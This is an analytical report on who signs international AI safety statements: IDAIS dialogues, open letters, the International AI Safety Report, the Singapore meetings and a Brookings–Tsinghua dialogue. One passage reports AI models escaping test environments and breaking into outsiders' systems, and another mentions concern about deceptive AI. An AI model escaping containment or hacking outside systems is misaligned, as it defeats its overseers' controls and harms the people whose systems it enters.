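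But the lead was short in one respect, because China adopted the Bletchley Declaration within two weeks of the Oxford statement's release. The 2021 norms had also included human control of AI, and Xue had chaired the body that wrote them. He was helping to write the government's opinion, so it may make little sense to ask whether his or the government's came first.

Another test is whether signatories support anything the government resists. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a worldwide slowing of the most advanced AI development. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), an analyst at the research company Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Five months earlier, Yao and Zhang had signed the London text, which called for delayed releases and proposed thresholds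 for all countries. The two positions can be reconciled, because the analyst was describing an objection to American terms. Still, the two men had gone further than their government had in public.

There is a strong case that signatories' closeness to government is an advantage. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and several signatories advise those leaders directly. A Chinese critic living abroad could speak more freely but would have no such access. Concordia AI similarly says that the views of experts in its newsletter do not represent official policy but help shape the domestic debate. Access does not guarantee influence, though, because officials also hear from ministries and companies that want faster growth.

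The value of closeness also depends on the signatory. Yao's signature is good evidence that an eminent scientist holds the view, because he has expressed it strongly to both Chinese and foreign audiences. Wei's signature is weaker evidence of his own beliefs but better evidence of what an institute under a ministry will tolerate. A Western official judging whether Beijing might accept a proposal could find Wei's signature more useful.

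The suspicion that Chinese signatories are holding something back is harder to answer, because a published text doesn't show what they would have said under other conditions. MIRI points out that Yao, Xue and Zeng have all voiced concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, so they are evidently free to speak on that subject. They may be much less free to criticise the Chinese state's own use of AI for surveillance or in its armed forces. The clearest evidence of independence would be a signature on a proposal that the Chinese government had publicly rejected, but none of the five statements appears to contain such a proposal.

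## Western signatories: companies, former officials and the cost of taking part

Thirty-one Western people signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. "Western" here means anyone who worked outside mainland China, except Kwok-Yan Lam and Ong Chen Hui, who work in Singapore. About half of the 31 are academics, and only Sam Bowman of Anthropic works mainly for a company.

| Western signatories | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Different people |
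|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 11 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Policy or non-profit | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Organiser's staff | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Government-linked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No post listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 15 | 10 | 18 | 17 | 31 |

The table classifies signatories by the first post that IDAIS lists for them. Sana Khareghani counts as an academic because she teaches at King's College London, although she used to head the British government's Office for AI.

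Only ten of these people worked in the United States when they signed, while 14 worked in other countries, including seven in Britain and three in Canada. Gillian Hadfield moved from Canada to the United States between statements, and the other six have no listed country.

Holding a meeting in China does not seem to keep Western guests away. Seventeen signed in Shanghai, almost as many as in Venice, although Bengio took part remotely. Only ten signed in Beijing, but SAIF was smaller then and had fewer staff to add as signatories.

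### Few company employees

Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advises Scale AI, which supplies developers with training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI. Dawn Song of Berkeley founded Oasis Lab, a company that does not build large AI models. Nobody on the first four lists has a listed post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Someone from one of these companies may have signed the London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published without its signatories' names.

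Employees of these companies do sign other international texts. In 2025, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the DeepMind scientist Ian Goodfellow signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for an international agreement on limits for AI. Other staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the three companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The companies therefore can't have a strict rule against endorsing red lines. But signing a public appeal is a much smaller step than spending several days in private with researchers from Chinese competitors.

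The organisers may also have chosen to invite few company researchers. In their 2023 guide, Guest and colleagues suggested that organisers consider leaving out people who are advancing the most capable systems, unless their presence would be especially valuable. Gardels wanted "disinterested" scientists to counter the companies, which is a different reason to prefer professors.

However, neither reason explains why the organisers accepted senior people from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun. If SAIF had a general policy against frontier developers, it evidently did not apply it in China. It is more likely that Western companies were reluctant to take part, or SAIF may have felt less need to invite them because it could already talk to their safety researchers elsewhere. Without the invitation lists, it is hard to say more.

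The shortage of company staff among the signatories affects the content of the statements. The Venice statement proposed safety cases, and Bowman was the only Western signatory whose main employer would have had to make them. He did not sign on his employer's behalf.

### Former officials and the current administration

The best-known former office-holder among the Western signatories is Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who is now an adjunct professor of climate justice at Trinity College Dublin. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Both signed only the Venice statement.

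Dan Baer signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and IDAIS lists no post for him. He is probably the Dan Baer who was President Obama's ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and later joined the Carnegie Endowment. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who signed the Oxford statement, was a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, but IDAIS lists only his university posts.

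None of the signatories has a listed post in the Trump administration, and none seems to be close to it. The nearest link is probably Hendrycks's role at xAI, since Musk worked for the administration until May 2025, but the connection is remote. The first three statements also came out before Trump returned to office. Only the Shanghai and London meetings took place under his second administration, and of those two, only the Shanghai list is public.

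A US official can get some idea of what Beijing will tolerate from the Chinese names on the Shanghai list, but a Chinese official would learn very little about Washington's position from the Western ones. Some Europeans are closer to current policymaking. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chairs the committee that drafts European technical standards for AI, and Karine Perset, who signed in Oxford, works on AI policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

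Someone close to the administration would find it difficult to sign a text like the London one, which calls for delayed releases. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) reported in September that Trump wanted to speed up AI development, even as AI companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. According to Brookings, the United States took part only at working level in a United Nations forum that year, and a White House science adviser spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The administration's talks with China in September showed that it is willing to discuss AI safety with the country, but it may prefer to do so through its own officials.

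### The Sanders panel

The attacks on a panel in Washington, a British espionage alert and an American lawsuit, all in 2026, illustrate the risks a Western scientist could face by taking part in such dialogues. All five IDAIS meetings took place earlier, so these events can't explain who is missing from the existing lists. None of the news coverage links them to a refused invitation, but they may affect how people respond to the next one.

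On 29 April 2026, ten days after the London meeting, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of about 75 minutes at the Capitol on existential risk from AI. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). All the scientists except Krueger had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements.

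The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Domino Theory reported that he compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the former Venezuelan president, for economic advice. Rick Crawford, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security in a television interview, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The aggregator added that there was no public finding of any intelligence breach.

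Other critics focused on the Chinese speakers' connections. Fox News pointed out that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by the science ministry. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but objected to discussing them with what he called foreign adversaries.

Fox News was right about Xue's committee, but the committee is also one of the reasons he is worth inviting. Organisers face a trade-off because the Chinese guests who could most affect policy are also the easiest for American critics to attack.

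Undeterred, Sanders said that if Trump could sit down with President Xi, American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). Xue argued at the event that the rivalry between the two countries was real but that there should be "safe zones" for cooperation on AI safety. Even some Americans who worry about AI wanted a tougher approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that lobbies conservatives, said the government must negotiate from strength because the Chinese Communist Party is an adversary (Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026)).

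Scientists who meet Chinese colleagues will not necessarily face the same reaction as Sanders. He is one of the best-known left-wing politicians in the country, and the event was live-streamed from the Capitol about two weeks before Trump was due to visit China. The critics seem to have said little about Tegmark and Krueger. A private meeting in London attracts less attention, at least until the organisers publish a statement. Still, a senator can ignore a hostile post by a cabinet member more easily than a young professor who depends on federal grants can.

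Officials also kept their distance from some scientists' meetings during the Cold War. Historical research cited by Guest and colleagues found that President Johnson's administration avoided the Pugwash meetings for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges. Taking part therefore hurt the scientists' access to their own government as well as their reputations.

### Espionage, export rules and competition law

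For British academics, the greater worry may be legal. On 30 September 2026, the domestic intelligence agency MI5 warned that the China General Technology Research Institute was funding research to improve the technical abilities of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI and cybersecurity, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

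MI5 accepted that many of them had acted in good faith, without knowing about the institute's ties to the ministry. Anyone who continued to work with it would now risk prosecution under the National Security Act. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to the heads of all British universities to make sure their staff ended any relationship with it. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "purely fabricated".

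The alert concerns one funder and does not forbid academics to meet Chinese scientists, and Jarvis called international partnerships vital. AsiaOne's report does not mention IDAIS, whose known donors are Western philanthropists. But seven of the 31 Western signatories worked in Britain, and an Oxford institute co-hosted the London meeting. A British academic who receives the next invitation would have good reason to ask who is paying and where the Chinese guests work. The university may also want to check the answers, especially since other academics had worked with the institute named in the alert without realising what it was.

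American participants also have to consider export rules. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export, even in conversation. The rules generally exempt published research, so a professor who discusses a published paper faces little risk, but an engineer who knows a company's unpublished training methods has to be much more careful, as does the employer.

Competition law became a more obvious problem in September 2026, when subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to restrict competition by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies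 could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

A joint statement could raise a similar question if employees of rival developers sign it. Bowman signed one statement with Zhipu's chief scientist in Venice and another with a co-founder of StepFun in Shanghai. The legal risk seems small, because all three signed as individuals and mostly asked governments to make rules. American law generally protects competitors' joint appeals to the government.

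Some requests would worry a company's lawyers more. Developers might agree among themselves to meet the Oxford statement's target for safety spending, but competition law restricts agreements of that kind. Nobody from a Western developer signed that statement. The London proposal for delayed releases would worry lawyers less if governments made the delays compulsory, since developers would then have less need for a private agreement.

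### What conveners can do, and what it costs

The simplest protection is for everyone to sign as an individual. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, added a standard disclaimer under a statement about AI and biological risks that Yao and Zeng signed with Western experts. It explained that affiliations were "for identification only" and did not imply that the institutions agreed. The lists on the IDAIS website give people's employers without such a disclaimer.

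A disclaimer makes it easier for an employer to say yes, but makes the signature less useful to a policymaker who wants to know what the employer will do. Readers may ignore the disclaimer anyway, since the employer's name is often the reason they notice the signatory. Guest and colleagues warned that trust within the group may suffer when a participant's organisation acts against what the participant said in the meeting, unless the others understand how little influence that person has. Bowman, for instance, could agree to a red line in Shanghai without being able to stop Anthropic from training a model that crossed it.

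Conveners can also hold meetings in a third country such as Singapore, whose government organised scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026 (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). The exchanges included researchers from Google DeepMind and Tsinghua as well as SAIF's Saad Siddiqui, so people missing from the IDAIS lists will sometimes attend a meeting in a more neutral country.

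A host government has its own aims. Singapore wanted to encourage investment in safety research, which companies can support more easily than a red line or a delayed release. Moving IDAIS to Singapore would also make it harder to arrange meetings with senior Chinese officials and executives, and fewer Chinese scientists might attend.

Besides leaving some names off the public list, organisers can apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. A company researcher could then criticise an employer's safety testing without being publicly named. But secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone to what they said, as Guest and colleagues acknowledge. It could also make a political attack worse, because a leaked list of Americans who had secretly met Chinese officials would look far more suspicious than Sanders's panel, which his critics could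 watch.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference on DNA research, by contrast, invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, believed this stopped the public from seeing the recommendations as the work of a secretive group of scientists. Guest and colleagues thought confidentiality would usually matter more at an AI safety meeting. They are probably right about the drafting sessions, but the case for openness seems stronger once a group asks governments to make laws.

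Finally, organisers can keep technical secrets off the agenda by focusing on concepts. This should reassure employers and reduce the risk of breaking export rules. It can also make the meeting less useful, because knowledge about making AI safe overlaps heavily with knowledge about making it more capable. Berg thought the technical discussions at Asilomar particularly interested the scientists and so kept them engaged in the rest of the conference.

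Guest and colleagues thought the danger of leaks was easy to exaggerate. Researchers who want to share an idea can already publish it, and those from rival countries are likely to be cautious with each other. Guest and colleagues worried more about military subjects, including cyberattacks, because participants might start to think about national advantage instead of shared risks. The London meeting still made cyberattacks its main subject. It focused on criminals and terrorists, but an American or Chinese specialist would find it hard to discuss in detail how such people might attack a power grid without revealing something their government would rather keep secret.

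## Open letters, government nomination and state-hosted meetings

Western and Chinese scientists can put their names to the same text without spending three days together. They can sign an open letter, accept a government's nomination to an expert panel, or contribute to a report from a government-hosted conference. The resulting lists of names look quite different from those of IDAIS, especially in how many Chinese people and company employees they include.

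### Open letters

Organisers of an open letter usually write a short text, privately ask well-known people to sign, publish it with those names at the top, and then invite others to sign on a website. The first names attract journalists, whose articles bring in more signatures. Most signatories never meet or help draft the text.

A drawback of collecting signatures through a web form is that anyone can enter a famous person's name. In March 2023, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's early list of signatories included people who had not signed. When the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement two months later, it verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

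More than 370 people had signed the extinction statement by its launch, but only three worked in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). They were Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, a researcher at Tsinghua. The heads of the leading Western developers were much easier to recruit. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signatories agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so chief executives could sign without committing to delay new models.

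Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Berkeley centre that co-organised the first IDAIS meeting, also helped organise the call. It started with more than 200 prominent signatories and now has more than 300, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, as well as over 90 organisations.

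The signatories want governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but they don't specify the lines. The organisers leave that to later talks between scientists and diplomats, though their examples include bans on mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Chinese scientists probably found it easier to sign because they didn't have to endorse a ban on mass surveillance.

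Nine of the prominent signatories of Global Call for AI Red Lines, or about 3%, work in mainland China. The front page shows Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue Lan. The list of initial signatories adds Tang Jie of Zhipu, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, Brian Tse, Zhan, and Liang Zheng, the vice dean of Xue's institute at Tsinghua. Seven of the nine had already signed an IDAIS statement, and Zhan had signed the extinction statement. The worldwide appeal therefore reached almost the same Chinese circle as the private IDAIS meetings.

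After the launch, the organisers invited people "of significant standing or achievement" to apply through a web form. They review each entry and send a confirmation email, but they evidently don't apply the standing requirement strictly. The open list includes students, someone listed as "Chief Self Director", and at least two people who appear twice. It adds only four people from mainland China: a professor in Guangzhou, a teacher in Guizhou, the founder of a Beijing law firm and the manager of a Tianjin company. A web form seems to be a poor way to find Chinese signatories, at least for an appeal that foreigners organise.

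Employees of Western developers were more willing to sign. The prominent signatories include 32 current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tang is the only prominent signatory from a large Chinese developer, but his company also signed as an organization, under the name Z.ai, and none of the three Western companies did.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a more drastic demand. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it, and the institute soon reported almost 65,000.

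*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Hinton among the first signatories, alongside Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the actor Stephen Fry. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute also names an executive called Peng Zhang, probably the chief executive of Zhipu, and other Chinese people may well be among the 65,000 signatories. An open letter can include people who would probably not draft a statement together, such as Yao and Bannon, who is a fierce opponent of the Chinese Communist Party.

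A letter from October 2026 relies much less on celebrity. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) lists its 420 signatories alphabetically, with Bengio 28th. The first 119 all use the title of professor or doctor, and many specialize in computer security. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026), from The Canadian Press, reports that dozens of the signatories are Canadian academics.

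They wrote the letter after several organisations disclosed that their AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into outsiders' systems. They want developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default, and an international body to set standards and record containment failures. Thomas Dietterich, who criticised the AI Impacts survey, also signed, so a narrow text about a recent failure can evidently attract scientists who dislike talk of extinction.

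It does not seem to have attracted many Chinese scientists. Of the first 119 signatories, only Duan Haixin of Tsinghua works in mainland China. At that rate, the whole list would include three or four signatories working there, though this may be an underestimate because common Chinese surnames such as Li, Wang and Zhang come later in the alphabet.

### Government nomination

Governments nominate some of the people who work on the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks without recommending policies. Bengio chairs the report, and its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named one member of its advisory panel. Bengio chose the writers and a separate group of senior advisers.

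The division of powers dates from the UK government's rules for the first report, the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Panel members comment on drafts, and the chair has the final say over the text. A member who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the objection. The IDAIS statements include no such notes.

Many governments chose officials for the panel. At least 16 of its 31 members in July 2025 worked for a government, a state agency or an intergovernmental body, according to the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. China nominated Zeng Yi, an IDAIS signatory, while the United States nominated Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

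The United States no longer had a nominee when the second report appeared. Bengio said it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. American academics still worked on the report because their places depended on the chair, not the US government. China kept its seat, but the panel allows only one nominee per country, however many suitable Chinese scientists there are.

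Bengio himself appointed three more people from Chinese institutions. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the 24 senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is one of 33 writers. Russell is also a senior adviser, so all four founders of IDAIS have a role in the report. The 18 companies that reviewed the text include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no mainland Chinese company.

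Still, Bengio also picked people who don't share his concerns. The rules call for a breadth of views, and the senior advisers include Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of forecasts of AI catastrophe. They could advise on the report without endorsing everything in it, because Bengio and colleagues state that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. The panel gave "technical feedback only". Its members are supposed to promote the findings at home, but the report doesn't commit them or their governments to any policy.

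The United Nations chose the members of its scientific panel on AI differently. The Secretary-General proposed 40 experts, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. China and the United States have two members each. One of the Chinese members is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud (Fudan University, 2026). No one from Alibaba is on the first four IDAIS lists.

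### The Singapore meetings

Singapore's government organised two exchanges, on 26 April 2025 and 18–19 May 2026, and each led to a report on research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. Scientists oversaw the content, while staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, helped coordinate the writing. In 2026 Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute also provided staff for the secretariat, so people with good contacts in both China and the West helped run the meeting.

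The drafting was more open than at IDAIS. For the first report, a planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, wrote a consultation draft and sent it to everyone at the conference (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, *The Singapore Consensus*, 2025). The committee then revised it over several rounds of comments. *Participants of SCAI 2025* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) has 111 entries.

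The reports name contributors rather than signatories and describe their views as personal. The committee was looking for points of broad agreement, so being named doesn't prove that a contributor supports every recommendation. A contributor's name is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature on an IDAIS statement, but company staff can more easily take part in the reports.

The table counts everyone named in the front matter of each report, including committee members, writers and the secretariat. It sorts them by listed employer, because the reports do not give the country where each person works. The Western developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

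| People named in the Singapore reports | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone named | about 113 | about 120 |
| From mainland Chinese organisations | 15 | 22 |
| Of these, from companies | 0 | 5 |
| From the five Western developers | 10 | 6 |
| From the US federal government | 0 | 0 |

In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, and more than half were from Tsinghua. In 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute's list also included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI. Of these five companies, only ByteDance and RealAI had provided signatories for the first four IDAIS statements. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had five people on the list, including its director, Zhou Bowen. Zhou, Yao, Xue, Zhang and Tse were five of the 14 members of the steering committee.

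The number of Chinese company staff rose even though China was tightening its travel controls at the time. The Alibaba contributor may have received official permission, travelled before the company's staff needed it, or commented remotely. Singapore is also easier to reach from China than London is, both politically and geographically.

The subject probably helped too. The 2026 report has a companion volume on managing the risks of AI agents, which act with little human supervision. The volume draws on developers' own safety practices, so company researchers could contribute as part of their normal work. The contributors also recommended research on making open-weight models harder to misuse, whereas the London IDAIS signatories wanted some releases delayed. An employee of Alibaba, which publishes many such models, can support that research without endorsing delayed releases.

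Officials also took part openly. The 2026 list includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, an Indian ministry and the European Union's AI Office. It also includes two people from CAICT, the Chinese ministry's research institute, but no counterpart from the US federal government.

### What each method gains and loses

The table compares these methods with the closed meetings of IDAIS. The Chinese counts are not strictly comparable, because some lists give a person's country and others only an employer, and because the IDAIS figure counts signatures, not people.

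| Method | Who chooses | How a person gets on the list | Mainland Chinese names | What the person commits to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Signs, then confirms by email or personal contact | 3 of more than 370 at launch | One sentence about priorities |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Two non-profits | Joins the initial list or applies through a form | 9 of more than 300 prominent signatories | Asking governments to agree on red lines, without naming them |
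| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Future of Life Institute at first, then anyone who agrees | Joins the initial list or signs after the launch | At least 2 of almost 65,000 | A ban until two conditions hold |
| Cybersecurity letter, 2026 | Scientists who agree with the text | Signs with academic title and institution | 1 of the first 119; 420 in total | Containment of hacking-capable models and public reporting of failures |
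| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments for the panel; the chair for writers and advisers | Nomination or appointment | 4, including China's nominee | Advice or writing, with no policy position |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Host government and partner organisations | Takes part in the meeting or the drafting | 15 of about 113; 22 of about 120 | Contribution to research priorities, as an individual |
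| IDAIS, first four meetings | Conveners and SAIF | Private invitation, then signature | 43 of 106 signatures | The whole statement, as an individual |

IDAIS has by far the largest Chinese share, about 41% of signatures, because of its purpose and small size. A convener with 30 places can reserve half of them for people from China, whereas the organiser of an open letter can't control the proportions once the public starts signing. The disadvantage is that IDAIS includes few Western company staff or current US officials.

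Open letters are better at attracting those Western employees, along with celebrities, politicians and specialists who would not give up three days for a meeting. They are worse at reaching Chinese people the organisers don't already know. They may also put off people who care whose names appear beside their own. On the Global Call's front page, Yao and Xue appear with Audrey Tang, whom the organisers describe as Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so appearing beside Tang could be awkward for a more junior Chinese academic. Organisers of a private meeting could avoid this by not inviting both people.

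Nomination brings in officials who would rarely sign an appeal to their own governments, and the chair can appoint critics who would reject an IDAIS statement. But governments are unlikely to nominate scientists they distrust, and a country loses its place when its government withdraws.

Singapore's approach has been the most successful at bringing together staff from large Western and Chinese developers. It has been less successful at recruiting people valued mainly for their fame. Hinton, for example, is in neither report. Advocates of binding limits might also see little point in attending, since the first report excluded policy research and contributors to the second described it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

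Changing the recruitment method has brought in many new Westerners but, until the 2026 Singapore meeting, few new Chinese participants. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed both 2025 appeals, advise Bengio on his report and helped steer the second Singapore exchange. Nobody listed under the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot or Tencent is among the Global Call's prominent signatories, the named contributors to Bengio's report or the participants named in either Singapore report.

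## Scientific prestige against influence over policymakers

Organisers can also choose guests for their access to governments rather than their scientific reputation. Policy experts from the United States and China began discussing AI in private four years before the first IDAIS meeting. Some of them say they contributed to an agreement between the two countries' presidents, which is a more specific claim than anyone has made for a scientists' statement.

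### The cost of a famous guest

Outsiders are more likely to notice a statement if a famous scientist signs it. Someone who drafts policy, or used to, can take its ideas to the people who might adopt them. If the number of places is fixed, each place given to a laureate leaves one fewer for policy advisers.

Conveners have to choose between scientific prestige and influence over policymakers mainly when they recruit Americans. The professors from Berkeley and MIT have prestige but little access to the current administration. In China, one signatory can have both, as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi do.

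Persuading advisers to sign is probably harder than finding seats for them. Staff of SAIF and FAR.AI provided nine of the 63 signatures in Venice and Shanghai, so the organisers could presumably have found room for a few more advisers. But a serving official who signed a call for legal limits on AI developers would seem to commit the government, and a former official who hopes to return to office may not want to be on record. Officials who are invited may therefore share their knowledge but decline to sign.

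Publicity can also limit influence. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua University, told Brookings that Track II talks are useful partly because governments have "total deniability" about the results. Officials can take up an idea from these talks without admitting where they heard it, whereas a laureate's signature is useful only if people see it.

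### Three routes into policy

The first route is to present directly to influential people, as the scientists did in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Shanghai they argued for a globally coordinated approach to deceptive AI, according to the IDAIS page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. IDAIS does not name the Chinese officials or say what they did afterwards, and the heads of state in Venice had already left office. None of the accounts mentions a presentation to serving American officials, so this route may have reached only one of the two governments that matter most.

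A second route to policymakers is through signatories who advise governments. It is difficult to tell what their signatures add, because they already had access to officials. MIRI quotes from Zeng's briefing to the UN Security Council in July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting. Zeng did not need an IDAIS statement to warn officials about AI. At most, the statement let him add that leading American and Canadian scientists agreed.

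Officials could also copy a statement's wording, which would be easier to check than a private conversation. The evidence would be convincing if scientists published a distinctive phrase or measure before it appeared in an official text, and it had no other obvious source. Ideally, an official would confirm the connection. No American or Chinese government text is known to meet all these conditions.

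The Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, and the World AI Conference opened in the same city the next day with a speech by Premier Li Qiang, as Concordia AI reported. The conference also released a global action plan on AI governance. Officials are very unlikely to have rewritten the plan overnight, so the dates show only that the scientists arranged their meeting around the conference, not that they influenced the plan.

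The most direct testimony comes from Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he claimed that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. He is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but he had an interest in the project's success and named no regulations. The group had also published only two statements before Venice. Singer and colleagues make a stronger case for the 2023 extinction statement's effect in China, because theirs comes from researchers rather than a convener.

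The International AI Safety Report, a longer document by some of the same scientists, is easier to trace in policy writing. In May 2026, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on US-China relations. According to AI Safety in China, the essay cited the report as evidence that governments everywhere have to manage the risks of AI. The report is probably easier for policy writers to use than a two-page appeal because it gives them evidence to cite and because China had nominated a member of its advisory panel.

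### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented alternative to IDAIS is a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) transcribes a public event at which members of the dialogue described its history. Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings proposed the talks in July 2019 to Fu Ying, the centre's chair. The first round took place that October. Fu, who helped to open this channel between policy experts, later supported the scientists' channel by signing three IDAIS statements.

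Most of the known participants are specialists in security or foreign policy. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Ryan Hass had worked on China in government, and Jacquelyn Schneider designs war games at the Hoover Institution. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. On the Chinese side, Lu Chuanying studies cybersecurity and Dong Ting studies technology and non-traditional security threats. Xiao said that more than 20 Chinese experts contribute, though not all of them attend every round.

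The two sides had held 11 rounds by January 2025, in third countries or online, with fairly stable teams. They published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks took pressure off the conversations. Private dinners also helped, and the members already knew each other when the pandemic forced the group online.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole found the memos about how AI systems fail to be the most useful, because they showed each side that the other understood the dangers. If either country believed the other didn't, it would have a reason to cut corners.

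Schneider's war games let participants discuss accidents without accusing anyone. The scenarios did not reveal which country's weapon had malfunctioned, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

The group's main publication is a glossary, which came out in August 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". The teams compared the definitions that the two governments had already published and tried to explain the differences, rather than writing a common definition of each term. Xiao was encouraged that the five main nuclear powers had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

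The dialogue took almost five years to produce its glossary, whereas IDAIS published four statements in 21 months. But an official can use a glossary without agreeing to any policy. Before using the Venice statement, the official would have to consider whether the government wanted to register models or require safety cases.

The same donors can support both approaches. The Berggruen Institute, which hosted IDAIS in Venice, has funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The dialogue's other main funder is the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest.

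### Credit for the nuclear agreement

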